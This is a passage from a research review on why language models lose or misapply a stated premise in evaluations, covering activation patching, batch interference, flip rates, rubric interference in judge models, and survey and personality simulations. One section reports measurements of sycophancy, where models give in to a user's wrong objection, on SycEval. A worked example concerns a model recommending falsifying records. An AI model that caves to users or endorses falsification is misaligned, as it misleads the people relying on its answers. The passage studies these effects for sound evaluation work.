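None of these explanations shows where in the network a condition stops affecting the answer. *Test, then Route* examines the internal activations of three small open models as they follow a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". An activation is the list of numbers a layer produces for each token. In a method called activation patching, the researchers ran the model on a base prompt and a second prompt, copied the last token's activation at one layer from the second run into the first, and checked whether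 the answer changed.

Suppose the base prompt uses the normal rule and the number 8, so the answer is "dog". The other prompts change the number, swap the two answers in the rule, or do both. Comparing them helps distinguish whether an activation carries the result of the test or the word to output.

| Prompt supplying the activation | Does the number pass? | That prompt's answer | Base answer if the layer carries the test result | Base answer if the layer carries the word |
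|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule, number 3 | No | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped rule, number 8 | Yes | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | No | Dog | Cat | Dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, copying activations from layers 20 to 22 transferred the result of testing the condition. An activation from the swapped rule with a passing number never changed the answer, while one with a failing number changed it in 97–100% of cases. From layer 23, the pattern reversed and the answer followed the copied word. The model therefore computes whether the condition is true before it selects the answer word. Across the three models and six languages tested, 17 of the 18 combinations met the researchers' standard for a separate stage that tests the condition.

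They also looked for a general component that turns the test result into an answer. One pattern they found in the activations switched "dog" and "cat" every time, but "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3% of cases. How a model chooses an answer may therefore depend on the particular words, although these tests could have missed a more complicated general mechanism.

In the same experiment, changing the activation at the number's own position affected the answer most around layers 14 and 15, but had no effect by layer 20. By then, the information had moved to the last token. A researcher who looked only at attention to the number in later layers might wrongly conclude that it no longer mattered.

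This is strong causal evidence about how these models follow a short rule, but it doesn't explain why a model would lose one. The study included only cases where the model answered all four prompts correctly. Each prompt also included eight worked examples, so the model could have learned the rule from them instead of from the sentence stating it. A premise such as the heading also sets no test to pass or fail, and the network may process it differently.

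The same method could help show where a model loses a condition. A researcher could find a long prompt in which the model gets an if-then rule wrong, then copy in the test result from a short prompt in which it gets the same case right. If the answer became correct, the model had probably failed to work out whether the condition was true. If the answer stayed wrong, the failure was more likely in the later step that turns the test result into an answer.

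## Do items in one prompt change each other's answers?

Interference means that an item's answer depends on the other items in the prompt or on their arrangement. Even a model that applies the heading perfectly can answer Dana's question differently in the battery than in a fresh prompt. Suppose item 30 describes an employee who spoke up and saved the company from a scandal. Reading it might make the model more likely to say that Dana should speak up too. Interference and loss of the heading both make a battery's answers differ from those given when each item has its own prompt, so the difference alone isn't evidence of loss.

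Interference can look like partial loss in the condition effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that in fresh prompts the model answers Dana's question with "no" 90% of the time under the heading and 20% of the time without it, an effect of 70 points. Suppose also that the other items in the battery reverse one verdict in ten at random, with or without the heading. The rates become 82% and 26%, and the effect falls to 56 points, although the model still uses the heading just as well. Dividing 56 by 70 would give a retention of 0.80. Comparing against the "beside" arm avoids this mistake because that arm contains the same forty items, so interference would shrink its effect to 56 points too.

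### Accuracy in large batches

Researchers first put several items in one prompt to save money. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, gave models up to six questions at once, all sharing the twelve worked examples at the top of the prompt. This cut token use by up to a factor of five. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, on ten sets of questions about common sense, arithmetic and language. The change in accuracy ranged from −4.0 to +3.0 points across the sets, and accuracy fell by about one point on average. These figures use the best batch size for each set, so they slightly understate the loss. On the five sets where they compared batch sizes, accuracy usually fell as batches grew, and on four of those sets it dropped markedly at six questions.

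Models from 2025 and 2026 can handle far larger batches. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation that trained people had already labelled. The models labelled each tweet's relevance, whether it described a problem or a solution, its topic, and its stance on Section 230, a US law that limits online platforms' liability for what users post. Each prompt covered one of these four variables and included the task instructions once, two worked examples per label, and between 1 and 1,000 tweets.

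Six of the eight models lost less than two points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 1 tweet to 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets. At that size, the Google and Alibaba models had lost three or four points. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two small OpenAI models that reason before answering, lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more. The scoring program also could not read many of their responses at those sizes.

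These results count against the idea that models generally lose coding rules as a prompt includes more items. If a model stopped applying the rules to the later tweets in a batch of 100, its accuracy should fall. Suppose its accuracy would be 30 points lower without the rules. A two-point drop would then mean that it had lost them for about seven of the 100 tweets.

The 30 points are a guess, though, because Pipal and colleagues did not test the models without the rules. Labels such as "relevant" and "problem" make much of the task clear, and a model might do nearly as well with only the labels. The study is therefore better evidence that models remember the task than that they keep applying each detail of its definitions. Interference between tweets may also have hidden some loss. For several models, accuracy on topics rose in larger batches, perhaps because seeing many tweets together made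 the boundaries between topics clearer.

A second experiment kept batches at 25 tweets but asked the models to code more variables per tweet. Going from one variable to 25 lowered the scores of seven models by 1.6 to 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano's by 15.5. Because the prompt also grew, from about 2,300 tokens with four variables to 5,700 with 25, Pipal and colleagues built a control that padded the four-variable prompt to 5,700 tokens with background text on content moderation. All eight models did as well with the padded prompt as with the shorter one. The extra variables therefore caused the drop, rather than the extra length, which agrees with the evidence on load. The control tested only about 3,400 tokens of filler and batches of 25, so it can't rule out an effect of length in batches of 1,000.

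### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Accuracy is an average, and it can stay the same while many of the verdicts behind it change. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 items twice, with different neighbours each time:

| | Right in the second batch | Wrong in the second batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the first batch | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong in the first batch | 10 | 10 | 20 |
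| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 20 verdicts have changed. The flip rate, meaning the share of items whose verdict changes when only the surrounding prompt changes, depends on how many errors the two runs share:

Flip rate = error rate in the first run + error rate in the second − 2 × share of items wrong in both

If the error rate is 20% in both orders, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and reported accuracy, so the verdicts could have been very stable or quite unstable.

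Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how often answers flip when items share a prompt. They gave five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters three tasks of 2,000 items each: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short science answers against a reference answer, and guessing the star rating that went with a review. The models judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. Xie and Alanwar then reduced each rating to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a science answer was fully correct.

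One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which the human grader marked correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct, with a probability of 97%, when it graded the answer alone. It marked the same answer partially correct in two of the three random batches and correct in the other.

Some instability is normal, because models react to trivial changes in a prompt. Xie and Alanwar therefore kept a batch together and renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, or ran the prompts one at a time to expose numerical noise. The table compares the largest of those three effects with the effect of a new random batch (percentage of decisions changed):

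| Model | Harm, new batch | Harm, trivial change | Grading, new batch | Grading, trivial change | Stars, new batch | Stars, trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Granite | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

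On harm and grading, a new batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions, two to three times as many as a trivial change did. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Whether a star rating was good or poor changed much less often, probably because the task is easy and few reviews are borderline. The number of stars changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, but most of those changes, such as from five stars to four, didn't cross the line between good and poor.

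AUROC, the usual measure of quality, barely reflected these effects. It is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Batching items instead of presenting them one at a time changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 for the five smaller models. For the larger models, it rose slightly on harm.

A simple model of judgement explains how so small a change in quality can go with so many flips. Suppose each item has a hidden score and the model says yes when the score exceeds a cut-off. Let D be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the batch and not from the item. If the cut-off is at the median and D is small, then:

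Flip rate ≈ √(2D) / π

A batch effect that makes up 1% of the variation would flip 4.5% of decisions, and one that makes up 10% would flip about 14%. The share of decisions flipped grows with the square root of the effect's share of the variation, so an effect too small to matter for the ranking of 2,000 items can still reverse the decision on many of the items near the cut-off.

On harm and grading, 6% to 21% of decisions changed even among items the model had been confident about when it judged them alone.

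The prompts for grading and stars included a qualifying condition about this problem. In the grading prompt, it was "Each answer is graded on its own," but the models' grades still depended on the other answers. The harm prompt had no such condition and its flip rates were similar, but the tasks differ too much to show whether the condition helped. A model may also be unable to follow the condition completely, even if it recalls it and tries to apply it, because nothing in an ordinary transformer stops the text of one answer from influencing the grade of the next.

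All nine models are open and fairly small by current standards, and they answered without written reasoning, so frontier models may be more stable. Xie and Alanwar do report similar effects from other work. They say Hida and colleagues found that 1% to 27% of decisions about which studies to include in a systematic review changed when items were presented in batches of 20 instead of one at a time.

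### Order, slot and neighbours

A new random batch changes three things about an item's surroundings: which 24 items share the prompt (its membership), the order of those neighbours, and the item's own slot. Xie and Alanwar separated them by changing only some at a time. These are the results for Gemma-4 on harmful comments:

| Arrangement compared with the original batch | What changes | Decisions changed (%) |
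|---|---|---|
| Same slot, same neighbours in a new order | Order | 7.8 |
| Same neighbours, whole batch reordered | Order and slot | 12.1 |
| Same slot, new neighbours | Order and membership | 10.8 |
| New random batch | Order, slot and membership | 13.0 |

The whole reordered batch and the new random batch differ only in which items they contain, so subtracting one rate from the other shows that membership adds 0.9 points. The same method gives 2.2 points for slot. The remaining 9.9 points come from order, and from cases where the effect of particular neighbours depends on the item's slot. The 7.8% in the first row slightly underestimates the effect of order, because Xie and Alanwar measured it at only five slots, including the first, where verdicts are unusually stable.

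Across the five smaller models on harm and grading, order accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips and membership for no more than 14%. Membership's share of the variation in the hidden scores was larger, at about 11% to 22% by the most precise estimate.

Rearranging the neighbours around an item caused most of the flips, even though it leaves the item at almost the same distance from the rating scale at the top of the prompt. This is a reason to doubt that the models were losing the scale. A tenfold increase in batch size should also have made more difference if distance from the instructions were the main cause. With five items in a prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made when each item was given alone, and with fifty items, 12% to 23% did.

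Some shifts went in one direction, though. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it read them alone and 31% in batches. A model could produce this shift by losing part of the scale's definition of harm, or by comparing each comment with worse ones nearby. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the scale was present in every arm. GLM-4 flagged 48% of comments whether it read them alone or in batches, but it still changed about 16% of its individual decisions between random batches.

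### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

Before a model writes its verdict on the twelfth item, it has read all 25 texts and written eleven verdicts, and either could influence the twelfth verdict. To test the two influences separately, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote the verdict on a chosen item, edited what came before, and recorded the probabilities for the next token. The replacement material came from a batch in which the same item appeared among different items.

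Swapping in only the other batch's verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and swapping in only its texts changed 9% to 26%, so both the neighbours' texts and their verdicts affect the model's answers. Swapping both changed 9% to 22%, less than the sum of the two separate effects in every case and often less than either one. Part of each separate effect may come from the mismatch between texts and verdicts, since a verdict of "harmless" beside an obvious threat could itself change the model's decision.

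The content of the earlier verdicts also affected the model's decisions. Lowering each verdict by one level changed between 8% and 54% of decisions, depending on the model and task. Replacing the verdicts with those the model had given when it judged the same neighbours individually changed only 2% to 12%.

These results are evidence that self-conditioning affects judgements as well as running totals, so a lapse on one questionnaire item could also affect the verdicts on later items.

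Items in one prompt can affect each other's answers even when the model doesn't see its own verdicts. In an earlier study of Chinese video comments, Xie and Alanwar used a commercial model that answers about each comment separately but has the whole batch in its context. Judging comments in batches of 16 instead of one at a time changed 9.2% of decisions on one public test set and 10.7% on another, whereas running identical batches twice changed under 2%. They haven't released the study's data, so other researchers can't yet check the results.

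### What voting leaves

One possible remedy is to have the model judge the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tried this on two random divisions of the items and counted how often the two majority verdicts still disagreed. Voting over three orders left 71% to 76% of the original flips, five orders left 60% to 69%, and nine orders, which take nine times as many runs as one, left 52% to 60%.

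The gain is modest for two reasons. First, reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it, so each item keeps the same 24 neighbours in every order. Second, flips decrease slowly because of the square root in the formula above. Even if batch membership had no effect, the model behind the formula predicts that a vote over nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips.

The other version uses a new random batch for each vote, which averages over the effect of the other items in the batch. This moves the result toward the model's usual verdict in batches, which may differ from its verdict on the item alone. Verdicts from a single batch differed from single-item verdicts on 16.0% of decisions on average, and the majority verdict of fifteen batches still differed on 12.6%, so only about a fifth of the disagreement was random variation that voting could remove.

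The single-item verdict isn't necessarily the better one. Xie and Alanwar looked at the items where it differed from the majority of fifteen batches. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority matched the human label more often. In the researcher's questionnaire, a stable difference between the battery and fresh prompts could come from a useful comparison between items, a harmful one, or loss of the heading, and she can't determine which by voting.

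### Several criteria for one response

Interference also occurs when a prompt contains one text and many criteria for judging it. Developers often give a judge model a checklist of criteria, called rubrics, which it can apply one per prompt or all in the same prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods on medical conversations from the public benchmark HealthBench and scientific answers from another benchmark, ResearchQA. The table gives the percentage of rubrics that received the same verdict under both methods, and the percentage of responses for which all the verdicts matched.

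| Judge | HealthBench, rubrics | HealthBench, whole responses | ResearchQA, rubrics | ResearchQA, whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 | 22 | 77.4 | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 34 | 76.8 | 23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 36 | 72.0 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3 | 8 | 71.1 | 12 |

A whole response counts as a match only if the verdicts on all its rubrics match. If each verdict independently had an 88.7% chance of matching, a response with ten rubrics, the most that the test allowed, would match only 30% of the time. The rubric figures are a better measure of interference, and they mean that 11% to 27% of the HealthBench verdicts changed when the judge saw the other rubrics.

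In one example, Qwen3-14B scored a response 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it applied each rubric alone. When it applied them together, it gave the response 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality. The total was 6 both times, so a researcher who looked only at totals would have missed both changes.

When the researchers shuffled the rubrics, Qwen3-14B kept all its ResearchQA scores the same only 26% of the time. When they added rubrics from unrelated conversations, Qwen3-32B kept all its original scores for only 20% of responses. The average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores also grew with the number of rubrics, from 0.20 points with two to 0.36 with eight on ResearchQA's scale of 0 to 4.

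The study presents this as interference rather than random noise, because each judge's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time across repeated runs. That may be a weak comparison, since the evaluations always chose the most likely next token, which leaves little room for repeated runs to differ. The study also didn't measure, as Xie and Alanwar did, how many verdicts change when the instructions are reworded, so some of the changes it attributes to interference may come from ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

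A rubric is like a premise with narrow scope because it defines a good response for only one verdict. A changed verdict could mean that the judge applied part of another verdict's rubric, or that it softened the score after writing a harsh comment for a neighbouring one. The test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The researchers reduced the problem by training judges to analyse each rubric in a list as they would analyse it alone. On ResearchQA, the training raised Qwen3-8B's agreement between separate and joint scores from 77% to 91%, but it didn't help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. Greater consistency also didn't always mean better judgement. Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench became more consistent, but their agreement with GPT-4.1, used as a reference, fell from 77% to 73%.

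### Surveys and personality tests

Researchers who give a model a questionnaire often want it to answer as a particular person, and the description of that person is a condition shared by all the questions. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents software with battery, single-item and sequential modes. In sequential mode, the questions come one after another in the same conversation, so the model sees its earlier answers but not later questions.

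They used the three modes to simulate 7,530 respondents to a US election survey, who had rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. Ten models produced 10.8 million answers. The individual error below is the average distance between a simulated answer and the real person's. The group error compares answers within a subgroup, such as people of the same gender, race and ideology. It is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. Both errors are in points on the survey's scale, and lower is better.

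| Model | Individual error, sequential | Individual error, battery | Individual error, single-item | Group error, sequential | Group error, battery | Group error, single-item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.7 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.0 | 21.9 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
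| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 18.7 | 18.2 | 27.5 |

Battery mode matched the groups better than single-item mode in eight of the ten models, but its effect on individual error was small in most of them. The larger models' individual errors were no higher in the battery than in fresh prompts. They should have been higher if the models had lost the description of the respondent over 16 questions. The test had no arm without the description, so it can't show how much the models used it in either mode.

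Interference between items can also make answers more realistic, as the battery's advantage illustrates. People who rate several groups in a row may judge each one relative to the others, and a model can do the same only if it sees the groups together. Answers from a battery may therefore be closer to the survey being simulated, even when they differ from answers to the same items asked separately.

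Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. One format put all 60 items in a single prompt, and the other gave each item its own prompt, with the posts repeated. The researchers also ran both formats without the posts. They compared the trait scores from all these runs, on a scale of 1 to 5, with the scores from the people's own answers.

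The posts seemed to help more when the items shared a single prompt. They reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, and Mistral 7B's on extraversion from 1.32 to 0.88. With one item per prompt, the reductions were generally smaller. For example, GPT-4's error on openness fell from 0.58 to 0.50.

But a larger gain doesn't mean that the models used the posts better when all the items appeared together. An error of 1.33 without the posts left a lot of room for improvement, and 0.68 is only slightly better than the 0.75 that Di Cursi and colleagues got by drawing agreeableness scores at random from a large earlier survey. The posts may have done little more than move an unusual default answer towards a typical one. In the same single-prompt format, Gemma 7B had a lower error on agreeableness, 0.57, without seeing any posts.

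The models also captured unusual people poorly, which the averages don't show. With one item per prompt, GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, but its error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. All the models are old, and the study gives little evidence that either format preserves personal information.

Earlier answers can affect later ones in personality tests too. CAPE, a framework by Sandhan and colleagues, keeps the preceding conversation in the context while a model takes such a test. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that Sandhan and colleagues found some models more sensitive to question order than others.

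People are also sensitive to question order. Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When the Clinton question came first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. When the Gore question came first, 57% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. But the share of respondents who gave different answers for the two men was about 22% in both orders. This pattern, called the QQ equality, holds approximately in dozens of surveys. Kang tested whether it also holds for a language model.

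The test used Qwen3-4B and 18 pairs of questions. After the first question, Kang inserted each possible answer into the conversation, asked the second question, and recorded the model's probabilities for its answer. Repeating this with the questions reversed gave the probability of every combination of answers. The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs. In 14 pairs, the changes in the two questions' probabilities of "yes" (or of the corresponding option) added up to more than 30 points, compared with 15 points in the Gallup poll.

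Kang warns against reading much into the failed equality, because the probabilities didn't behave like the spread of opinion in a survey. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model was more than 99% certain in over half the measurements. The order effects were often complete reversals instead of gradual shifts. They also depended on which answer was labelled A and which B. In one pair, the combined change was 136 points out of a possible 200 with one labelling and 19 with the labels swapped.

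This pilot tested only one small model and asked the questions in separate turns, not all at once. But it shows a risk for any yes-or-no questionnaire given to a model that is nearly certain of every answer. The researcher could run her forty items in the same order a hundred times and get the same verdict on Dana each time, although moving one question might reverse it.

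## How does a lost condition affect evaluation results, and what prevents it?

When a model loses the heading, its answers shift towards those it would give with no heading at all, and a short formula gives the size of the shift. Take the discriminating items whose right answer under the heading is no, such as Dana's. Count how often the model says yes, which means advising an employee to press a manager to act. Let p1 be the rate of yes answers when the heading governs the answer, p0 the rate when it doesn't, and r the probability that it does. Then:

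Observed rate = r·p1 + (1 − r)·p0

Suppose, with invented figures, that p1 is 0.10 and p0 is 0.60 for two models. They behave identically under the heading and identically without it. The only difference is r, which is 0.95 for model A and 0.70 for model B:

Model A: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.125

Model B: 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.25

Model B looks twice as ready to send employees to their managers, although it gives the same advice as model A whenever it applies the heading. Subtracting p1 from the observed rate leaves the error:

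Error = (1 − r)(p0 − p1)

That comes to 2.5 points for model A and 15 for model B. The error is zero for items like the one about deleting the test records, where p0 and p1 are equal. If only ten of the forty items were like Dana's and the rest were unaffected, the difference between the two models' errors would shrink from 12.5 points to about 3 over the whole questionnaire. That could still change the order of models with similar scores.

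If the heading always determines the answer when it is beside the item, r equals retention. Model B's condition effect would be 50 points with the heading beside the item and 35 points with it at the top, and 35 ÷ 50 is 0.70.

But the researcher can't always use an average r. Suppose model B's items are split equally between two kinds. On one kind, its habit of saying yes is strong (p0 = 0.90) and the heading governs half the answers. On the other, the habit is weak (p0 = 0.30) and the heading governs 90% of them. The average p0 is still 0.60 and the average r is still 0.70, but the observed rates are 0.50 and 0.12, which average 0.31 rather than the 0.25 the simple formula gives. If models lose conditions most easily where their habits are strongest, the simple formula understates the error.

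She could also run the formula backwards to recover p1 from the observed rate:

p1 = (observed rate − (1 − r)·p0) ÷ r

The estimate of p1 is sensitive to r. With model B's observed rate of 0.25, p1 is 6% if r is 0.65 and 13% if r is 0.75. To estimate r, she also has to ask some items with the heading beside them, which gives p1 for those items directly. The correction is therefore useful only for roughly extending the estimate from those items to the rest.

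### Rankings, trends and character

A third model, C, gives the wrong advice twice as often as model B when both apply the premise, with a p1 of 0.20 and the same p0 of 0.60. If model C's r is 0.95, its observed rate is 22%, so it still ranks ahead of model B, whose observed rate is 25%.

The same arithmetic can create a trend within one battery. If a model's r falls from 0.95 at slot 2 to 0.70 at slot 38, its rate of yes answers doubles from 12.5% to 25%. A reader might conclude that the model becomes more confrontational as the questionnaire goes on.

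Claims about a model's values are the most vulnerable to a lost condition, because they treat the model's answers as evidence of a lasting disposition. For example, the figures show only that model B more often answers as if nobody had told the customers, which is not enough to conclude that it encourages employees to challenge their managers.

The error can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose another questionnaire opens with "Assume nobody will ever check the records" and is used to measure how often the model recommends falsifying one. If the model does so 40% of the time under the premise and 5% without it, an r of 0.70 gives an observed rate of 29.5%, which understates how often the model recommends falsification when nobody is checking.

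The error can also cancel out in an overall rate. The researcher made "yes" the right answer for half her discriminating items. If losing the heading lowers the rate of yes answers from 90% to 75% on that half and raises it from 10% to 25% on the other, the overall rate is 50% either way. She should report the two halves separately.

Because r is also a property of the model, the observed rate describes the advice that anyone who writes a forty-question prompt will get. It is the right measure if the evaluation is meant to predict answers to such prompts. But the heading was included to find out what model B advises once it takes the premise into account, and 25% isn't a good estimate of that.

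### One instruction, moved by a turn

In a September 2026 audit of SycEval, Gupta and colleagues found that a measured trait changed with the placement of an instruction. In the multiple-choice part, the model answers a question correctly and the user then argues for a wrong answer. An instruction to reply with a single letter appears either in the user's objection or one turn earlier, in the question. A second part, with free-form answers, moves SycEval's own request for a concise answer in the same way.

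| Test | Model | Change in giving in when the instruction moves to the question (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-3B | +19.0 | 0.046 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-4B | −7.8 | 0.017 or 0.10 |
| Multiple choice | Difference between the two | 26.8 | 0.0059 |
| Free-form | Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 | 0.0025 |
| Free-form | Qwen3-4B | +0.7 | 0.49 |
| Free-form | Difference between the two, shared items | 6.1 | 0.0475 |

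The multiple-choice figures come from the 36 items that both Qwen models answered correctly unaided. Moving the instruction made one model give in more and the other less. Their ranking stayed the same, but the gap between them, measured on each model's own set of items, grew from about 25 points to 48.

The evidence for opposite directions is only suggestive. Researchers who run many tests usually require smaller p-values, because some tests will look significant by chance. The p-value of 0.0059 remains significant when Gupta and colleagues correct for their six main tests, but not when they correct for all 41, or for just the 13 in the placement experiment. They also report two different p-values for Qwen3-4B's own change, and only one is significant. And the instruction's wording changed slightly along with its position.

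The free-form test avoids the wording problem by moving a sentence without changing it. The sentence's placement affected Llama-3.1-8B, while any effect on Qwen3-4B was within 4.5 points of zero in an equivalence test. But when the objection also named an answer, the difference between the models disappeared, with changes of −4.6 points for Llama and −4.8 for Qwen3-4B (the latter not significant). All three models are small, and the instruction concerns format, so the audit doesn't show how much moving a premise would change a frontier model's results.

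It also doesn't show that losing the instruction caused the changes. In the multiple-choice test, Llama's median reply to the objection was one character when the objection contained the instruction and 284 characters when the instruction came one turn earlier. Llama had either stopped following the instruction or taken it to cover only the first answer, but its rate of giving in changed by only 7.0 points, which was not significant. Qwen3-4B replied with one character in both cases, so it was still following the instruction, but its rate of giving in fell anyway. Placement can apparently alter a measured behaviour even when the model still follows the instruction.

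### A condition can hold in a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing

Retention of 1.00 would remove the error in the formula, but the answers might still not measure what the researcher says they measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared eight open models' self-reports with how likely the models were to give particular replies to users. The self-reports came from two questionnaires about values and two about personality.

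For the comparison, Song and colleagues used 104 real requests for advice or opinions, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires, so a reply could be linked to a value such as benevolence or a trait such as extraversion. Song and colleagues computed the probability that a model would write each reply. They averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each value or trait, then ranked the values and traits for each model.

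They compared rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings, with ρ at 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. Agreement between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities was only 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for personality.

The results behind those averages varied widely. Qwen 3 235B's reply probabilities correlated at 0.90 with one personality questionnaire and 0.05 with the other. Rankings of only five traits change easily, so single-model figures mean little, but the overall gap was statistically significant for both values and personality.

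Part of the reason seems to be that the purpose of questionnaire items is obvious. When Song and colleagues reworded items to disguise the value or trait being measured, the models' answers to items on the same subject became less consistent. A model can give similar answers because it recognises what the items are about, even if it has no general tendency to act as its answers suggest.

Assigning a demographic persona as a condition shifted the models' questionnaire answers in the same direction as differences between real demographic groups, but the same kind of shift did not appear in the reply probabilities. Even if the models retained the persona perfectly throughout the questionnaire, this would not show that it shaped their ordinary replies.

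The reply probabilities aren't a perfect measure of behaviour either. The models didn't write the replies, and adding up the log-probabilities of a reply's words favours short replies. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison using the average log-probability per token, and the gap remained. They also found that people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies those people identified with, so the two measures can be related. Another possible explanation for the persona result is that the fixed replies don't differ in the ways that demographic groups do.

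In the questionnaire about the faulty product, good retention of the premise supports a claim only about the forty answers. To say how the model would advise a real employee, the researcher would need to test it on realistic requests for advice under the same premise.

### One item per prompt

Giving the model one item per prompt removes most of the causes of a lost condition. The heading is next to the question, no other items can influence the answer, and the model has no earlier verdicts to imitate.

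Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method in *PTCBENCH* to test whether circumstances change a model's apparent personality. Their benchmark has six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as divorce or losing a job. They gave the model one item of a standard personality questionnaire at a time, with the situation stated in the prompt. They also shuffled the five answer options so that a preference for the first option, for example, wouldn't be mistaken for a personality trait.

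Conditions stated this way can have a large effect. When GPT-4o-mini received a personality description with high, medium or low extraversion, it scored 52.5, 34.9 and 20.9 for extraversion, out of a maximum of 60. Its scores for the other four traits also rose with the level described.

The results for places and events are harder to use, because the prompts differed in more than the situation. The prompt with a situation also listed the model's scores from an earlier test and some of its earlier answers, and told it to "immerse yourself fully in this situation". The baseline prompt contained none of this. Any shift could come from the situation, such as a divorce, from the old scores, or from the hint that a shift was expected. A cleaner baseline would keep the old scores and the instruction, but describe an uneventful week.

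The sizes of the shifts are also doubtful. Yu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4's scores on two traits fell by more than 12 points after a divorce, but divorce has the smallest effect of the six events on that model in their table of average changes. They also reran any assessment whose repeated runs disagreed too much, which makes scores look steadier than they are. The researcher shouldn't copy this, because disagreement between runs may mean that a condition is only partly working.

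Even with clean prompts, giving a model one item at a time doesn't help if it ignores a premise right beside the question, and it doesn't settle whether the heading covers a shopper who has never bought from the company. It also prevents the model from comparing items. Such comparisons made simulated survey answers slightly more realistic in tests by Kreutner and colleagues, but they are mostly a nuisance in a test of whether a model applies one premise to unrelated cases.

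### Restating the condition beside each item

If the researcher needs all forty items in one prompt, she can print the heading above each item. This removes the distance between the heading and the question, but leaves the other items and the model's earlier verdicts in the context. The evidence that repetition helps is mixed. It clearly helped only some of the models in *LongIns*, and restating a broken rule often, but not always, restored compliance on StateTrack-Bench.

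Restating a condition can also make it stronger than the researcher intended. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that repeating an assertion in a prompt sometimes changed a model's answer, sometimes failed to, and sometimes stopped having any further effect. A model that reads forty times that the company has told its customers may give the premise more weight than one that reads it once, and may apply it to the rival firm in item 36.

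A related risk is that the model starts to write about the condition. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports tests that increased small models' attention to a system prompt without repeating it. With an instruction to answer only in French, the share of long outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% in a model with half a billion parameters. In a model three times that size, however, the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, since the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. Such comments can appear in written explanations but not in yes-or-no verdicts.

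Over-emphasis would also distort retention, which is measured against the "beside" arm. Suppose the condition effect is 60 points for a single item with one copy of the heading, 72 points for a battery with forty copies (the "beside" arm), and 54 points for a battery with one copy at the top. Retention is then 54 ÷ 72, or 0.75, but it would be 0.90 if measured against the single item. Some of the apparent loss would come from the repeated heading increasing the effect in the "beside" arm.

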